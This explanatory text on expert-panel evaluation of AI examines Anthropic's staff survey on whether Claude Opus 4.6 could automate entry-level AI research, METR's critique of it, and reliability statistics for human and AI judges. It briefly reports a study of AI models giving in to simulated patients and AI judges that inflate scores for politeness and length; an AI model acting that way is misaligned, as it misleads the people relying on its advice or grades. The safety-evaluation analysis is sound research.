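In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff to judge whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic sees this ability as an early warning, because AI that automates AI research could advance faster than safety measures can keep up. The company's automated tests could no longer settle the question, since the model had passed most of their thresholds.

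Respondents to the survey judged whether the model had a more than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. They were to assume improvements to its tools and scaffolding, the software that organises a model's work. Anthropic reported the first answers in the system card, the report on testing that accompanies a new model. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already replace such a researcher.

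Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more optimistic answers. Several had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey, for example by doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and rates the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low.

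METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a review of this part of the report in May. The review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), gives a slightly different count. Anthropic had told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up, so the accurate result would be that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in a revised report and to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding.

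Even if we accept zero out of 16, up to 17% of technical staff could believe that the model meets the threshold, by the same one-sided method as before. If the person who gave no direct answer did believe it, the limit would be 26%. In a smaller survey of seven people, none of whom believed it, the limit would be 35%.

It is less clear how low the share needs to be. Anthropic set no cut-off in advance, but expected that a model over the threshold would get many positive answers across most areas of its research. The final count is strong evidence against that. If half the staff believed the model qualified, a random sample of 16 would include no believers only once in about 65,000 surveys. The first answers are much weaker evidence. If half the staff believed it, a sample of 16 would include five or fewer believers about 10% of the time. The two-sided interval for five out of 16 runs from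 11% to 59%.

Most of the survey's statistical strength thus comes from conversations with five people, whom Anthropic selected because of their answers. Asking them to clarify was sensible, given the contradictions. But some of the eleven may also have misunderstood the question, which would have made them too pessimistic about the model. Because Anthropic followed up with only one side, the count could move in only one direction. METR also thought that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey, though it saw summaries of the follow-ups and found no reason to suspect strong pressure. It classed this as a minor issue.

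METR put the small sample in the same minor category and was more concerned about the answer options. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people could have thought the chance was 40% and still have chosen it. Surveying 1,600 people with the same options wouldn't have fixed this, because someone who thought the chance was 1% would have chosen the same answer as someone who thought it was 40%. METR recommended surveying more people and either adding an option for less than 1% or letting people give any percentage.

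METR also doubted that the respondents could judge the matter accurately, however many there were. Its own randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work. None of the limits in this section addresses this question of validity, because they describe how many staff hold a belief, and that belief may be false.

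In METR's summary, the survey provides "little evidence" about the overall level of risk. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a key area of research.

Anthropic repeated the survey in April with 18 people, for a stronger model called Claude Mythos Preview. One person thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, but this time it didn't hold one. The share of optimistic first answers was no higher than for Opus 4.6, although the new model did better on Anthropic's automated research tests. Perhaps the staff had come to expect more of an entry-level replacement, or perhaps the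 change was too small to detect with such samples. Anthropic now based its decision mainly on its everyday experience of using the model.

The February judgement is no longer current. By August, Anthropic was seeing signs that its models were getting faster at automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It had also introduced a test made from problems its staff had already solved, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi (2026). The best internal model found the root cause of 62.8% of these problems, while Anthropic would expect a full substitute for its research staff to reach 85%. The test replaces employees' forecasts with results they can check, but someone still has to decide where to set the threshold.

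### The assumption of random sampling

Every limit in this section assumes that researchers drew their experts at random from the population they want to describe. Anthropic did not do this. Its earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of its models, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. This time it deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, though it recognised that people who rarely use a model can't judge it well. The mix was probably an improvement, but the 17% figure accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, not for how Anthropic chose its 16 experts. Even a random sample of Anthropic's staff would support conclusions only about its staff, and researchers elsewhere might see the model differently.

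Recruiting through acquaintances can do more damage. Suppose only 20% of a profession would pass an answer, but 90% of people from the lead researcher's old department would. If the researcher recruits three former colleagues from that department, there is a 73% chance that all three pass the answer. The formula then gives a lower limit of 37%, above the true figure of 20%. With three specialists drawn at random from the whole profession, the chance of this error would be less than 1%.

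Recruiting more people from the same circle makes the error worse. Ten former colleagues would all pass the answer 35% of the time, and when they did, the formula would put the minimum share at 74% even though the true share was still 20%.

Random sampling of experts is difficult because many fields have no complete list of members, and many experts would refuse to spend a week scoring answers. Researchers who can't sample randomly can still say which population their raters plausibly represent. The three experts who judged the AI-written leaflets on neuromyelitis optica represent, at best, the specialists at their own hospital.

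## Agreement between raters and the reliability of their average

Researchers who can't choose their experts at random can still check how well those experts agree. If three specialists give very different verdicts on the same answers, another three would probably give different verdicts again. Reliability is how far scores would stay the same if other raters of the same kind had given them, and researchers estimate it from the agreement within a panel.

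### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict. In the invented study, all three specialists passed 30 of the AI's 50 answers and exactly two passed another 10. Suppose that only one specialist passed 4 of the remaining answers and nobody passed the other 6. The verdicts of the first two specialists might then look like this:

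| | Second specialist passes | Second specialist rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist passes | 34 | 4 | 38 |
| First specialist rejects | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 38 | 12 | 50 |

The two raters agree on 42 of the 50 answers, or 84%. Each passes 76% of the answers. If they picked those answers at random, both would pass an answer 58% of the time and both would reject it 6% of the time, so they would agree about 64% of the time by chance.

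Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. Here it is 0.56, so the two specialists' agreement is 56% of the way from chance level to perfect.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when raters pass almost everything. Two raters who each pass 95% of outputs would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time by chance. If each rejected 5 answers out of 100 and they had no rejected answers in common, they would still agree on 90% of the answers, but kappa would be −0.05. For a panel meant to catch bad answers, the 90% figure would be misleading, because the raters disagreed about every answer that either of them rejected.

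Kappa depends on the mix of good and bad outputs as well as on the raters. Suppose two specialists each misjudge 10% of answers, independently. They agree on 82% of answers whatever the mix. If half the answers are good, kappa is 0.64, but if 95% are good, it falls to 0.25, even though the raters are just as careful. A low kappa can therefore come from careless raters or from a batch of outputs with little variety, and readers need the raw agreement and the pass rates to tell which.

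Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters and copes with missing verdicts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the average disagreement between two verdicts on the same output and Dₑ is the average disagreement between two verdicts drawn at random from the whole set. Researchers can also build in distances, so that a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

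In the invented study, the three specialists are unanimous on 36 answers and split 2–1 on 14. In each split, two of the three pairs of raters disagree, so Dₒ is 14 × ⅔ ÷ 50, or 0.19. Passes make up 114 of the 150 marks, which gives a Dₑ of 0.37. Alpha is therefore 0.49.

When three raters answer a yes-or-no question, at least two must agree, even if they answer at random, because there are only two possible verdicts. Reporting that at least two of the three specialists agreed on every answer would therefore sound much better than an alpha of 0.49, but it would not be evidence that their ratings are reliable.

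### A 92% consensus with an alpha of 0.34

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (August 2026) shows how much the two kinds of figure can differ. A team led from the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg collected 24 papers on whether a virus related to one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. Seven specialists from the university, in fields such as oncology and virology, assessed the papers, with three assigned to each. The team then compared the specialists' answers with those of four AI models.

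The three experts answered 14 multiple-choice questions about each paper, 336 in all. At least two of them chose the same option on 310 (92%). Krippendorff's alpha for the same answers was 0.34, which the team recognised as a sign of poor agreement. The team stopped using alpha, designed its own measures, and described the experts' reliability as strong.

A majority was easy to reach on these questions. Most had four options, and one had only two, which guaranteed a majority among three raters. Three people answering at random would have produced a majority on about two-thirds of the 336. If one option drew 70% of answers and the other three drew 10% each, three people answering at random at those rates would reach a majority 87% of the time, not far below the experts' 92%.

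The experts' answers seem to have been lopsided. Ten of the 14 questions asked whether the paper supported a criterion for a cancer-causing microbe, and a single paper rarely tests all ten. The team's other figures imply that all three experts agreed on between half and three-quarters of the questions, so any two experts agreed between 64% and 81% of the time. If the team calculated alpha in the usual way, a value of 0.34 implies chance agreement of roughly 46% to 71%, compared with 25% if four options were equally popular.

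The team dropped alpha on the grounds that, with only three or four raters per question, one different response had a large effect on agreement and did not reflect the broader trend. This is true of a single question, where one dissenter among three raters reduces the share of agreeing pairs from 100% to 33%. But alpha pools all 1,008 answers, and one more dissent would change it by less than 0.01, so an alpha as low as 0.34 requires many disagreements.

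The team could have made a better argument against ordinary alpha, which is that it counts every disagreement equally. On the ten criteria, answering that the paper had not examined the question and answering that its findings were inconclusive both earned zero points, yet alpha counts a disagreement between these answers as heavily as one between "supports" and "refutes". One expert chose "supports" and another "refutes" on only 4 of the 336 questions. A version of alpha that weights disagreements by their size would have allowed for this and kept the correction for chance, which the team's own measure lacks. The data support the claim that these experts rarely reached opposite conclusions, but give much weaker support to the claim that three other experts would have chosen the same answers.

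The team also excluded a set of questions that let experts tick several options. For the same paper, some experts ticked "appropriate methodology" and others "inappropriate methodology". The AI models struggled with this format too, so the format may well have been the problem, but removing the questions with the worst agreement also makes the reported agreement look better.

Weak agreement among experts makes it easier for an AI to pass as one of them. The team judged GPT-5 indistinguishable from the experts overall because adding its answers did not lower their agreement. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, illustrate the danger with 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had labelled each X-ray, and three other radiologists and several AI models labelled the same set. When the original five were unanimous, the other three radiologists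 matched their label 95% of the time on average. When the five split 3–2, the other three matched the majority only 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

One task was to spot medical devices such as tubes, scored on a scale that combines missed findings and false alarms. On the unanimous cases, the radiologists scored 0.98 and the AI models scored more than 0.20 lower. On the cases with a 3–2 split, the radiologists scored 0.72 and the models about 0.76. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately by level of expert agreement. Averaged over all the cases, a weak system can look much like an expert, because nobody can score well on the cases where experts disagree.

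### Variance components

Kappa and alpha suit verdicts such as pass and fail. For scores from 1 to 5, researchers more often use generalizability theory, which splits the spread in scores into variance components. A variance component is the part of the spread that is due to one source. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent sources add up.)

Suppose the specialists' scores for the AI's 50 answers have a total variance of 1.0. Of this, 0.3 comes from differences in quality between the answers, as specialists in general would see them. Another 0.2 comes from differences in leniency between specialists, since some give higher scores to everything. The remaining 0.5 is residual variance, which includes a specialist's particular liking for one answer and lapses of attention that they might not repeat the next day.

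The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that comes from the outputs. If leniency counts as error, the figure for a single rater is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5) = 0.30,

and if it doesn't, the 0.2 drops out and the figure rises to 0.38. *Intraclass correlations* (1979), the classic source, distinguishes six forms of the coefficient, so a report that gives "the ICC" without naming the form leaves the reader guessing.

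Whether leniency matters depends on how the scores are used. If the researchers want to rank the 50 answers and every specialist scores all of them, leniency cancels out, because a harsh specialist who takes half a point off every answer doesn't change the order. But if different specialists score different answers, an answer may rank low only because a harsh specialist scored it.

If the researchers want to know how many answers reach a fixed score, the specialists' leniency matters even when every specialist scores every answer. Suppose the passing score is an average of 3.5 and the AI's answers would average 3.8 with a typical panel. About two-thirds would pass. The average leniency of a panel of three has a standard deviation of √(0.2/3), or 0.26 points. A panel stricter than usual by that amount would pass only about half the answers, and one more lenient by the same amount would pass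 nearly 80%. Adding questions would not reduce this variation between panels.

### How averaging raises reliability

Averaging over several raters leaves the real differences between outputs intact, while independent errors partly cancel. With k raters, the error variance falls to 1/k of its size. If a single rater has reliability ρ, the average of k raters therefore has reliability

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

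This is the Spearman-Brown formula. For a single-rater reliability of 0.23, three raters give 0.69/1.46, or 0.47. Turned round, the formula gives the number of raters needed for a target reliability R:

k = R(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − R)).

To reach 0.8 from 0.23 takes 13.4 raters, so in practice 14. From 0.5 it takes only four, and three already give 0.75.

| Single-rater reliability | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 | Raters needed for 0.8 |
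|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 130 |
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 16 |
| 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 14 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 2 |

A reliability of 0.47 means that if a second panel of three scored the same outputs, its averages would correlate with the first panel's at only about 0.47. Multiplying the standard deviation of the panel's averages by √(1 − reliability) gives the standard error for a single output. If the averages have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the standard error is 0.58 points. The 95% interval for any one answer then extends about 1.1 points to either side, which on a five-point scale is enough for a mediocre answer to be scored as a good one.

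Researchers can also use variance components for planning, by estimating them in a first study and then calculating the reliability of designs they haven't tried. With the components above, seven specialists are enough to rank the answers with a reliability of 0.8. Measuring the answers' absolute level with the same reliability takes ten, because differences in leniency between specialists then count as error. When researchers compare whole systems, the choice of questions is another source of error.

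The formula assumes that the extra raters are as good as the first ones and that their errors are independent. Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the raters make.

### Fifteen experts on simulated counselling

Single-rater reliabilities near 0.2 occur in practice. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 counselling experts to rate 18 Japanese-language sessions in which AI models played both counsellor and client. Eleven of the experts had at least ten years' experience. The panel scored the sessions on five scales from 1 to 5, four of which came from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change.

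The single-rater reliability was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four of the scales, including empathy and overall quality. It was 0.03 on the fifth, which measured how well the counsellor handled "sustain talk", or what clients say in favour of staying as they are.

Kiuchi and colleagues report that the panel's average has a reliability of 0.79 to 0.84 on the first four scales and 0.30 on the fifth, sustain talk. These figures are for an average over all 15 experts, but only eight to ten rated each session. For nine raters, the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.69 to 0.76 on the first four scales and 0.22 on sustain talk. For three, it gives 0.43 to 0.51 and 0.08. Even the nine-rater figures are rough, because different experts rated different sessions and chose their own workload.

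The experts had no calibration session. Training would probably have raised their agreement, but it would have taken a lot of time. Earlier projects gave raters about 40 hours of training in the full version of these scales, and agreement on some dimensions was still only fair. The coefficient that Kiuchi and colleagues used also counts differences in leniency between raters as error, so the experts may have agreed more on how the sessions ranked than on what scores they deserved.

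The 0.03 probably reflects the sessions more than the experts. The experts described the simulated clients as compliant and repetitive, with little resistance, and rated their naturalness 4.65 out of 10 on average. If a client rarely objects, a counsellor has little chance to show skill at handling objections, so the sessions hardly differ on that scale and almost all the variation in scores comes from the raters. More varied clients might have raised the reliability with the same panel, just as kappa rises when a batch contains more bad answers.

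Reliability was low for single sessions, and one expert's score for one session meant little, but the experts as a group could distinguish between two versions of the AI counsellor. Sessions in which the counsellor had detailed instructions scored 0.83 points higher overall than sessions by the same model with minimal instructions, based on 54 expert ratings for each version.

### Uncertainty about reliability itself

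Small panels give imprecise estimates of reliability. In the counselling study, the single-rater reliability for empathy was 0.20, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.39. At 0.20, the average of 16 raters would have a reliability of 0.8. Reaching the same reliability would take 36 raters at the lower end of the interval and seven at the upper end. A researcher who recruited 16 experts for the next study could therefore have less than half the number needed, or more than twice as many. This estimate came from 15 experts, and most panels have far fewer.

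*Interrater Reliability for Multilevel Data*, a simulation study, reports that small numbers of raters were the main source of bias and imprecision in these coefficients. The problem is worst for leniency, because a panel of three provides only three averages to compare. If leniency follows a bell curve, the 95% interval for its variance component with three raters runs from about a quarter of the estimate to about 40 times it. An estimate of 0.2 would then have an upper limit of nearly 8, which is more than a five-point scale allows. With a panel of ten, the interval runs from about half the estimate to just over three times it.

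The residual component is easier to estimate because every answer contributes to it. With three specialists and 50 answers, an estimate of 0.5 would have an interval from about 0.4 to 0.7. A small panel can therefore give a fair idea of how consistently its members rank outputs, provided other specialists would be about as consistent. But it can show almost nothing about how the pass rate would change with a different panel.

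Software can hide the problem because many standard formulas for the uncertainty of agreement coefficients allow for the sampling of outputs but treat the raters as fixed. In *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat raters as fixed when they calculate reliability. This follows because reliability concerns whether other raters would have given similar scores.

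The guidelines by ten Hove and colleagues also cover incomplete designs, in which different raters score different outputs. Such designs can be an advantage if they are planned. In the invented study, three specialists each score the AI's 50 answers, which makes 150 scores. Fifteen specialists who each score ten answers would also produce 150 scores, three for each answer, but would give a much better estimate of how much specialists differ. The researchers would have to assign the answers at random, make sure the specialists' sets overlap, and adjust for differences in leniency in the analysis. *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* recommends fitting a random-effects model by maximum likelihood and finding the confidence intervals by simulation.

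### Agreement without validity

High agreement doesn't establish validity, which is the degree to which scores reflect the quality they are meant to measure. The Stanford chapter compares a reliable but invalid measure to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. If the three specialists all learned from a guideline since found to be wrong, they may unanimously pass an answer that repeats the error, and their alpha could still be 1.

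Researchers can even raise agreement in ways that make the ratings less valid. If specialists had to score answers by length, they would agree almost perfectly, but their scores would give no information about quality. Real rubrics do this in milder ways. For example, Zhou and colleagues trained their experts to prefer shorter code. Letting raters talk until they agree also raises the final agreement, but that agreement is not evidence that they would have reached the same verdict separately.

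The AI judges in the counselling study were consistent in this sense. Kiuchi and colleagues had four AI models score every session three times. Claude Opus 4.8's scores for overall quality had a reliability of 0.82 from one run to the next, far above the 0.25 for a single expert, but they averaged 1.17 points higher than the experts' scores. The other three models gave even higher scores. The AI judges often gave higher scores for a respectful tone and quick progress towards a plan, while the experts complained of shallow emotional reflection. The AI scores may therefore have been reliable measures of politeness and order rather than of overall quality.

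Many researchers accept an alpha above 0.8, but this rule of thumb has no particular connection to the size of error that would matter in their study. *Reliability in evaluator-based tests* took 300 time measurements from video, averaged over three experts, and simulated 4,900 evaluators with different errors to find how large an error was possible at each value of alpha. It then tested a group of newly trained evaluators. All of them had an alpha above 0.9, but one still made errors too large for the purpose. This check required reference values, which most expert panels lack.

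Low agreement doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. A surgeon and a physiotherapist may disagree about advice on back pain because they belong to different schools of thought, and each might give the same verdict again a year later. The Spearman-Brown formula treats such differences as noise to average away. Some researchers bring in another expert to settle disagreements, but Elangovan and colleagues point out that this adjudicator's verdict is one more opinion, and a different adjudicator might have decided the other way.

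Suppose 60% of a profession belongs to a school of thought that would give an answer 5 points, and 40% to one that would give it 1. A large panel would reliably produce a mean of about 3.4, which makes the answer look mediocre although no specialist thinks it is. A panel recruited from only one school would agree perfectly and would not reveal the division. Researchers can guard against both errors by recording each rater's training and publishing the individual scores alongside the average.

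## Shared errors and whether AI judges can enlarge a panel

Adding raters makes a panel more accurate if the raters make different mistakes, because a majority vote or an average can then correct individual errors. Suppose each specialist correctly judges whether an answer meets professional standard 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of a three-person panel is then right 89.6% of the time, and the majority of a five-person panel 94.2%, by the same calculation as for the two-of-three rule.

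In practice, specialists tend to find the same answers difficult. Suppose each of them is right 95% of the time on three-quarters of the answers, but only 35% of the time on the rest, perhaps because those answers repeat a claim from an outdated textbook. Each specialist is still right 80% of the time overall. But a majority of three is now right only 81.5% of the time, and a majority of five 80.8%. A very large panel would be right 75% of the time, less often than a single specialist, because it would get every easy answer right and every hard one wrong.

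### The effective number of raters

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources gives only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. For a panel, this smaller number is the effective number of raters.

It follows from the variance of an average. Suppose n raters score an answer, each rater's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is nσ² for the raters themselves plus ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

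σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

With m independent raters, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.5, three raters count as 1.5 independent raters. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no panel can count as more than two.

| Correlation between errors | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters | 30 raters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
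| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |

If specialists' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from three specialists to thirty adds the equivalent of less than half an independent rater. Suppose one specialist's error has a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The standard deviation for the average of three specialists is 0.40 points if their errors are independent and 0.57 if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more specialists cannot bring it below 0.49.

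This ρ is the correlation between raters' errors, while the ρ in the Spearman-Brown formula is the reliability of a single rater. Reliability is high when raters' scores rise and fall together, whether because the raters are following the quality of the answers or because they are making the same errors. Agreement alone can't separate these two causes, so researchers can estimate the correlation between errors only with answers whose quality they already know, such as answers in which they have planted mistakes.

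Shared errors most weaken claims that rest on unanimity. In the earlier example, three specialists who each wrongly passed 10% of substandard answers, independently of one another, all passed the same one only 1 time in 1,000. But suppose half of each specialist's mistakes come from a flaw that none of the three was trained to notice. All three then pass about 1 in 20 substandard answers. If researchers search 50 substandard answers for one that all three passed, the chance of finding at least one rises from 5% to 92%.

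### Where shared errors come from

Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, analysed experts whose opinions depend on each other because they share information. Specialists who learned from the same textbooks are likely to overlook the same mistakes, and colleagues in one laboratory also share local habits. Researchers can reduce this overlap by recruiting from several institutions, but they can't remove an error that the whole profession has learned. In that case, a unanimous panel would accurately reflect professional opinion and could still be wrong.

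People who built an AI system also make poor independent raters of it, since they know what it was meant to do and usually want it to succeed. They are easy to exclude, and Zhou and colleagues did so for EvalAgent. A shared answer key is harder to deal with. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners graded law essays against model answers they had written themselves. A mistake in a model answer could have misled all three examiners and the AI judges that used the same key.

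Raters who know which answers came from an AI may all lean the same way, and blinding can remove much of this effect. The blinding was particularly strong for the Thai examiners, who weren't told that any of the 50 candidates were AI models. Eight were, and the other 42 were law students or practitioners. The researchers had the AI essays copied into the same kind of answer booklet as the others and shuffled the pile. Raters who don't know that AI answers are included are less likely to look for an AI's style.

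### Discussion before scoring

Discussion can make a panel more or less accurate than a vote. Without discussion, a vote among the three specialists who are each right 80% of the time is right 89.6% of the time. If they discuss the output and a specialist who spots a flaw can always prove it to the others, the panel is wrong only when all three miss it, so it is right 99.2% of the time. If the most senior specialist always gets their way, the panel is right 80% of the time, the same as a single rater. If a mistaken specialist always persuades the others, the panel is right only when all three start out right, which happens 51.2% of the time (0.8³).

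Which of these is closest probably depends on the kind of error. A wrong drug dose is easy to demonstrate, so discussion should help a panel whose members sometimes read too quickly. Whether an answer is "sufficiently empathetic" is much harder to demonstrate, so members may defer to whoever is most confident or senior.

In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) had raters discuss their disagreements in a study of advice for community health workers in Rwanda. Five AI models and local clinicians had each answered 524 questions. Six other clinicians, all general practitioners from one district hospital, worked in two groups of three. In each group, two clinicians separately scored every answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, then met to settle differences of more than one point, with the third guiding the discussion.

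A consensus is a reasonable standard for medical advice, since committees write clinical guidelines in a similar way. But Williams and colleagues didn't record how the scores changed during discussion, so nobody can tell how often it corrected an oversight and how often it spread a mistake. They also removed 18 cases that the clinicians couldn't settle. The clinicians' alpha of 0.55 therefore measures agreement after the largest disagreements had been resolved or removed, and it would probably have been lower if they had scored separately.

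Researchers can keep the benefits of discussion by having raters score privately first, then discuss and record any changes. The private scores show how far the raters agree independently, and the revised scores can serve as the panel's verdict. Training raters together before scoring has a similar drawback to discussion, because they may adopt the same questionable reading of the rubric. Akarajaradwong and colleagues therefore skipped calibration to see how examiners differ in normal practice.

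### AI judges that agree with each other

In the Rwandan study, a clinician's evaluation of one answer cost $9.17, while an evaluation by the most expensive AI judge cost about $0.12, so adding AI judges is a tempting way to enlarge a panel. AI judges also often agree with each other more closely than experts do.

The Thai study shows why closer agreement need not mean greater accuracy. In a mock bar examination, 50 candidates each wrote three essays on civil and commercial law. All three examiners and three AI judges graded the 15 essays by five of the candidates, using the same question, grading rules and model answer. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the AI judges.

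With only 15 essays, the 95% intervals are wide, from −0.09 to 0.71 for the examiners and from 0.54 to 0.91 for the AI judges. The whole gap in alpha comes from one question. On the other two, both panels had an alpha of 0.75.

On the remaining question, three candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the code that decides the case. The grading rules give 0 or 1 for a right conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't specify which applies when a decisive section is missing. One examiner gave the three essays 1, 1 and 2 points. The other two examiners gave them 6 to 8, and the AI judges gave them 5.5 to 7. The AI judges noticed the omission and mentioned it in all their written explanations.

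Akarajaradwong and colleagues then extended the AI panel to 26 models. On the three disputed essays, 22 models gave scores in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, three gave scores between the lenient and strict readings, and one came close to the strict examiner. None consistently reproduced the strict reading. The count of 22 is slightly generous because it includes every model that averaged at least 5, while the lenient examiners never scored below 6, but the models still clearly leaned toward the lenient reading.

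If the Bar Council ruled that the strict examiner was right, nearly all the AI judges would have scored these essays several points too high. If it ruled for the other two examiners, the AI judges would be roughly right. Their alpha would be 0.77 in both cases. Companies train AI models on overlapping text and in similar ways, so shared errors are plausible. If the errors of 26 AI judges had a correlation of 0.8, the judges would count as only 1.2 independent raters.

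Other studies found similar patterns. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), which tested health-care chatbots in Indian languages, two AI judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with human raters' scores. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two doctors and three AI judges read 95 simulated medical conversations and decided whether an AI had given in to the patient, properly refused or avoided the issue. On the main question of whether it had given in, the AI majority agreed with each doctor about as well as the doctors agreed with each other (kappa above 0.93). But one doctor classed 5% of the conversations as avoidance and the other 11%, while the AI majority never used that category.

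Combining AI judges can cancel the errors that differ between them. In the Rwandan study, GPT-5 was much harsher than the clinicians and Gemini 2.5 Pro much more lenient. The best single judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on 4 of the 11 criteria. A match meant at least a 95% probability that the judge's expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. The best weighted combination matched on 5, but Williams and colleagues chose its weights to fit the same clinicians' scores, so even that small gain may come partly from the fitting. An equally weighted average of all five judges matched on only 1.

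No combination helped with demographic bias, such as advice that treats patients differently because of their sex or ethnicity. The clinicians saw some potential for bias in the answers, but the AI judges gave nearly every answer a perfect score, so their average was nearly perfect too. All five AI judges also tended to give longer answers higher scores, and for three of them this effect was much stronger than for the clinicians. These were 2025 models with fairly simple instructions, so current ones may do better.

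The clinicians' odds of giving a higher rating were 2.65 times as great for an answer by a fellow clinician as for one by an AI. This preference for their own kind was larger than any AI judge's. It could reflect a bias the clinicians shared, or the human answers could have been better in ways the AI judges missed.

AI judges may still be a better substitute for experts than lay people are. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI replies to distressed people endorsed the person's view of events, for example by agreeing that a friend was to blame. Two AI judges largely agreed with clinically trained raters. A majority of lay raters spotted this endorsement in only 60% of the cases where both trained raters had identified it.

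AI judges can't add to the sample, though, when the goal is to estimate the share of a profession that would pass an answer. If three specialists and 26 AI judges all pass it, the sample still contains only three specialists, and the lower limit on that share is still 37%.

### Agreement with experts above the level between experts

AI judges sometimes agree with individual experts more often than the experts agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) needed to compare many AI-written reports, each describing initial experiments on an idea for language model research. To test how well GPT-5.5 could judge the reports, they recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise. Each person chose the better of two reports without knowing which method had produced them. Five people judged each of ten pairs.

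Two experts who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time, while the AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time. The AI judge chose the same report as the expert majority for 8 of the 10 pairs.

An AI judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, even if it knows no more than they do. Suppose that for each pair of reports, 70% of all qualified experts would prefer one and 30% the other. Two randomly chosen experts then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. A judge that always picks the more popular report agrees with a random expert 70% of the time. Either of two experts may hold the minority preference, but this judge never does, so it disagrees with an expert only when the expert holds it. Such a judge would match the majority of five experts on about 84% of pairs.

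The study's results are close to all three of these figures, so the AI judge may well have tracked what most experts preferred, but the evidence is thin. The 95% interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the 58% for pairs of experts, and the Wilson interval for 8 out of 10 runs from 49% to 94%. Artiles and colleagues then relied on the judge for 224 comparisons of reports.

An average of human experts would have the same advantage over an individual, so a fairer test would compare how well the AI judge and a single expert each match the other experts.

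### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this comparison into a formal test. It needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items. In the invented study, it would work as follows for the pass marks on the AI's 50 answers:

1. An AI judge marks the same 50 answers as the three specialists.
2. The researchers set the first specialist aside. For each answer, they calculate the share of the other two specialists whose mark matches the AI judge's, and the share whose mark matches the first specialist's.
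3. They count how often the AI judge does at least as well as the first specialist, and how often the specialist does at least as well as the AI judge. Ties count for both.
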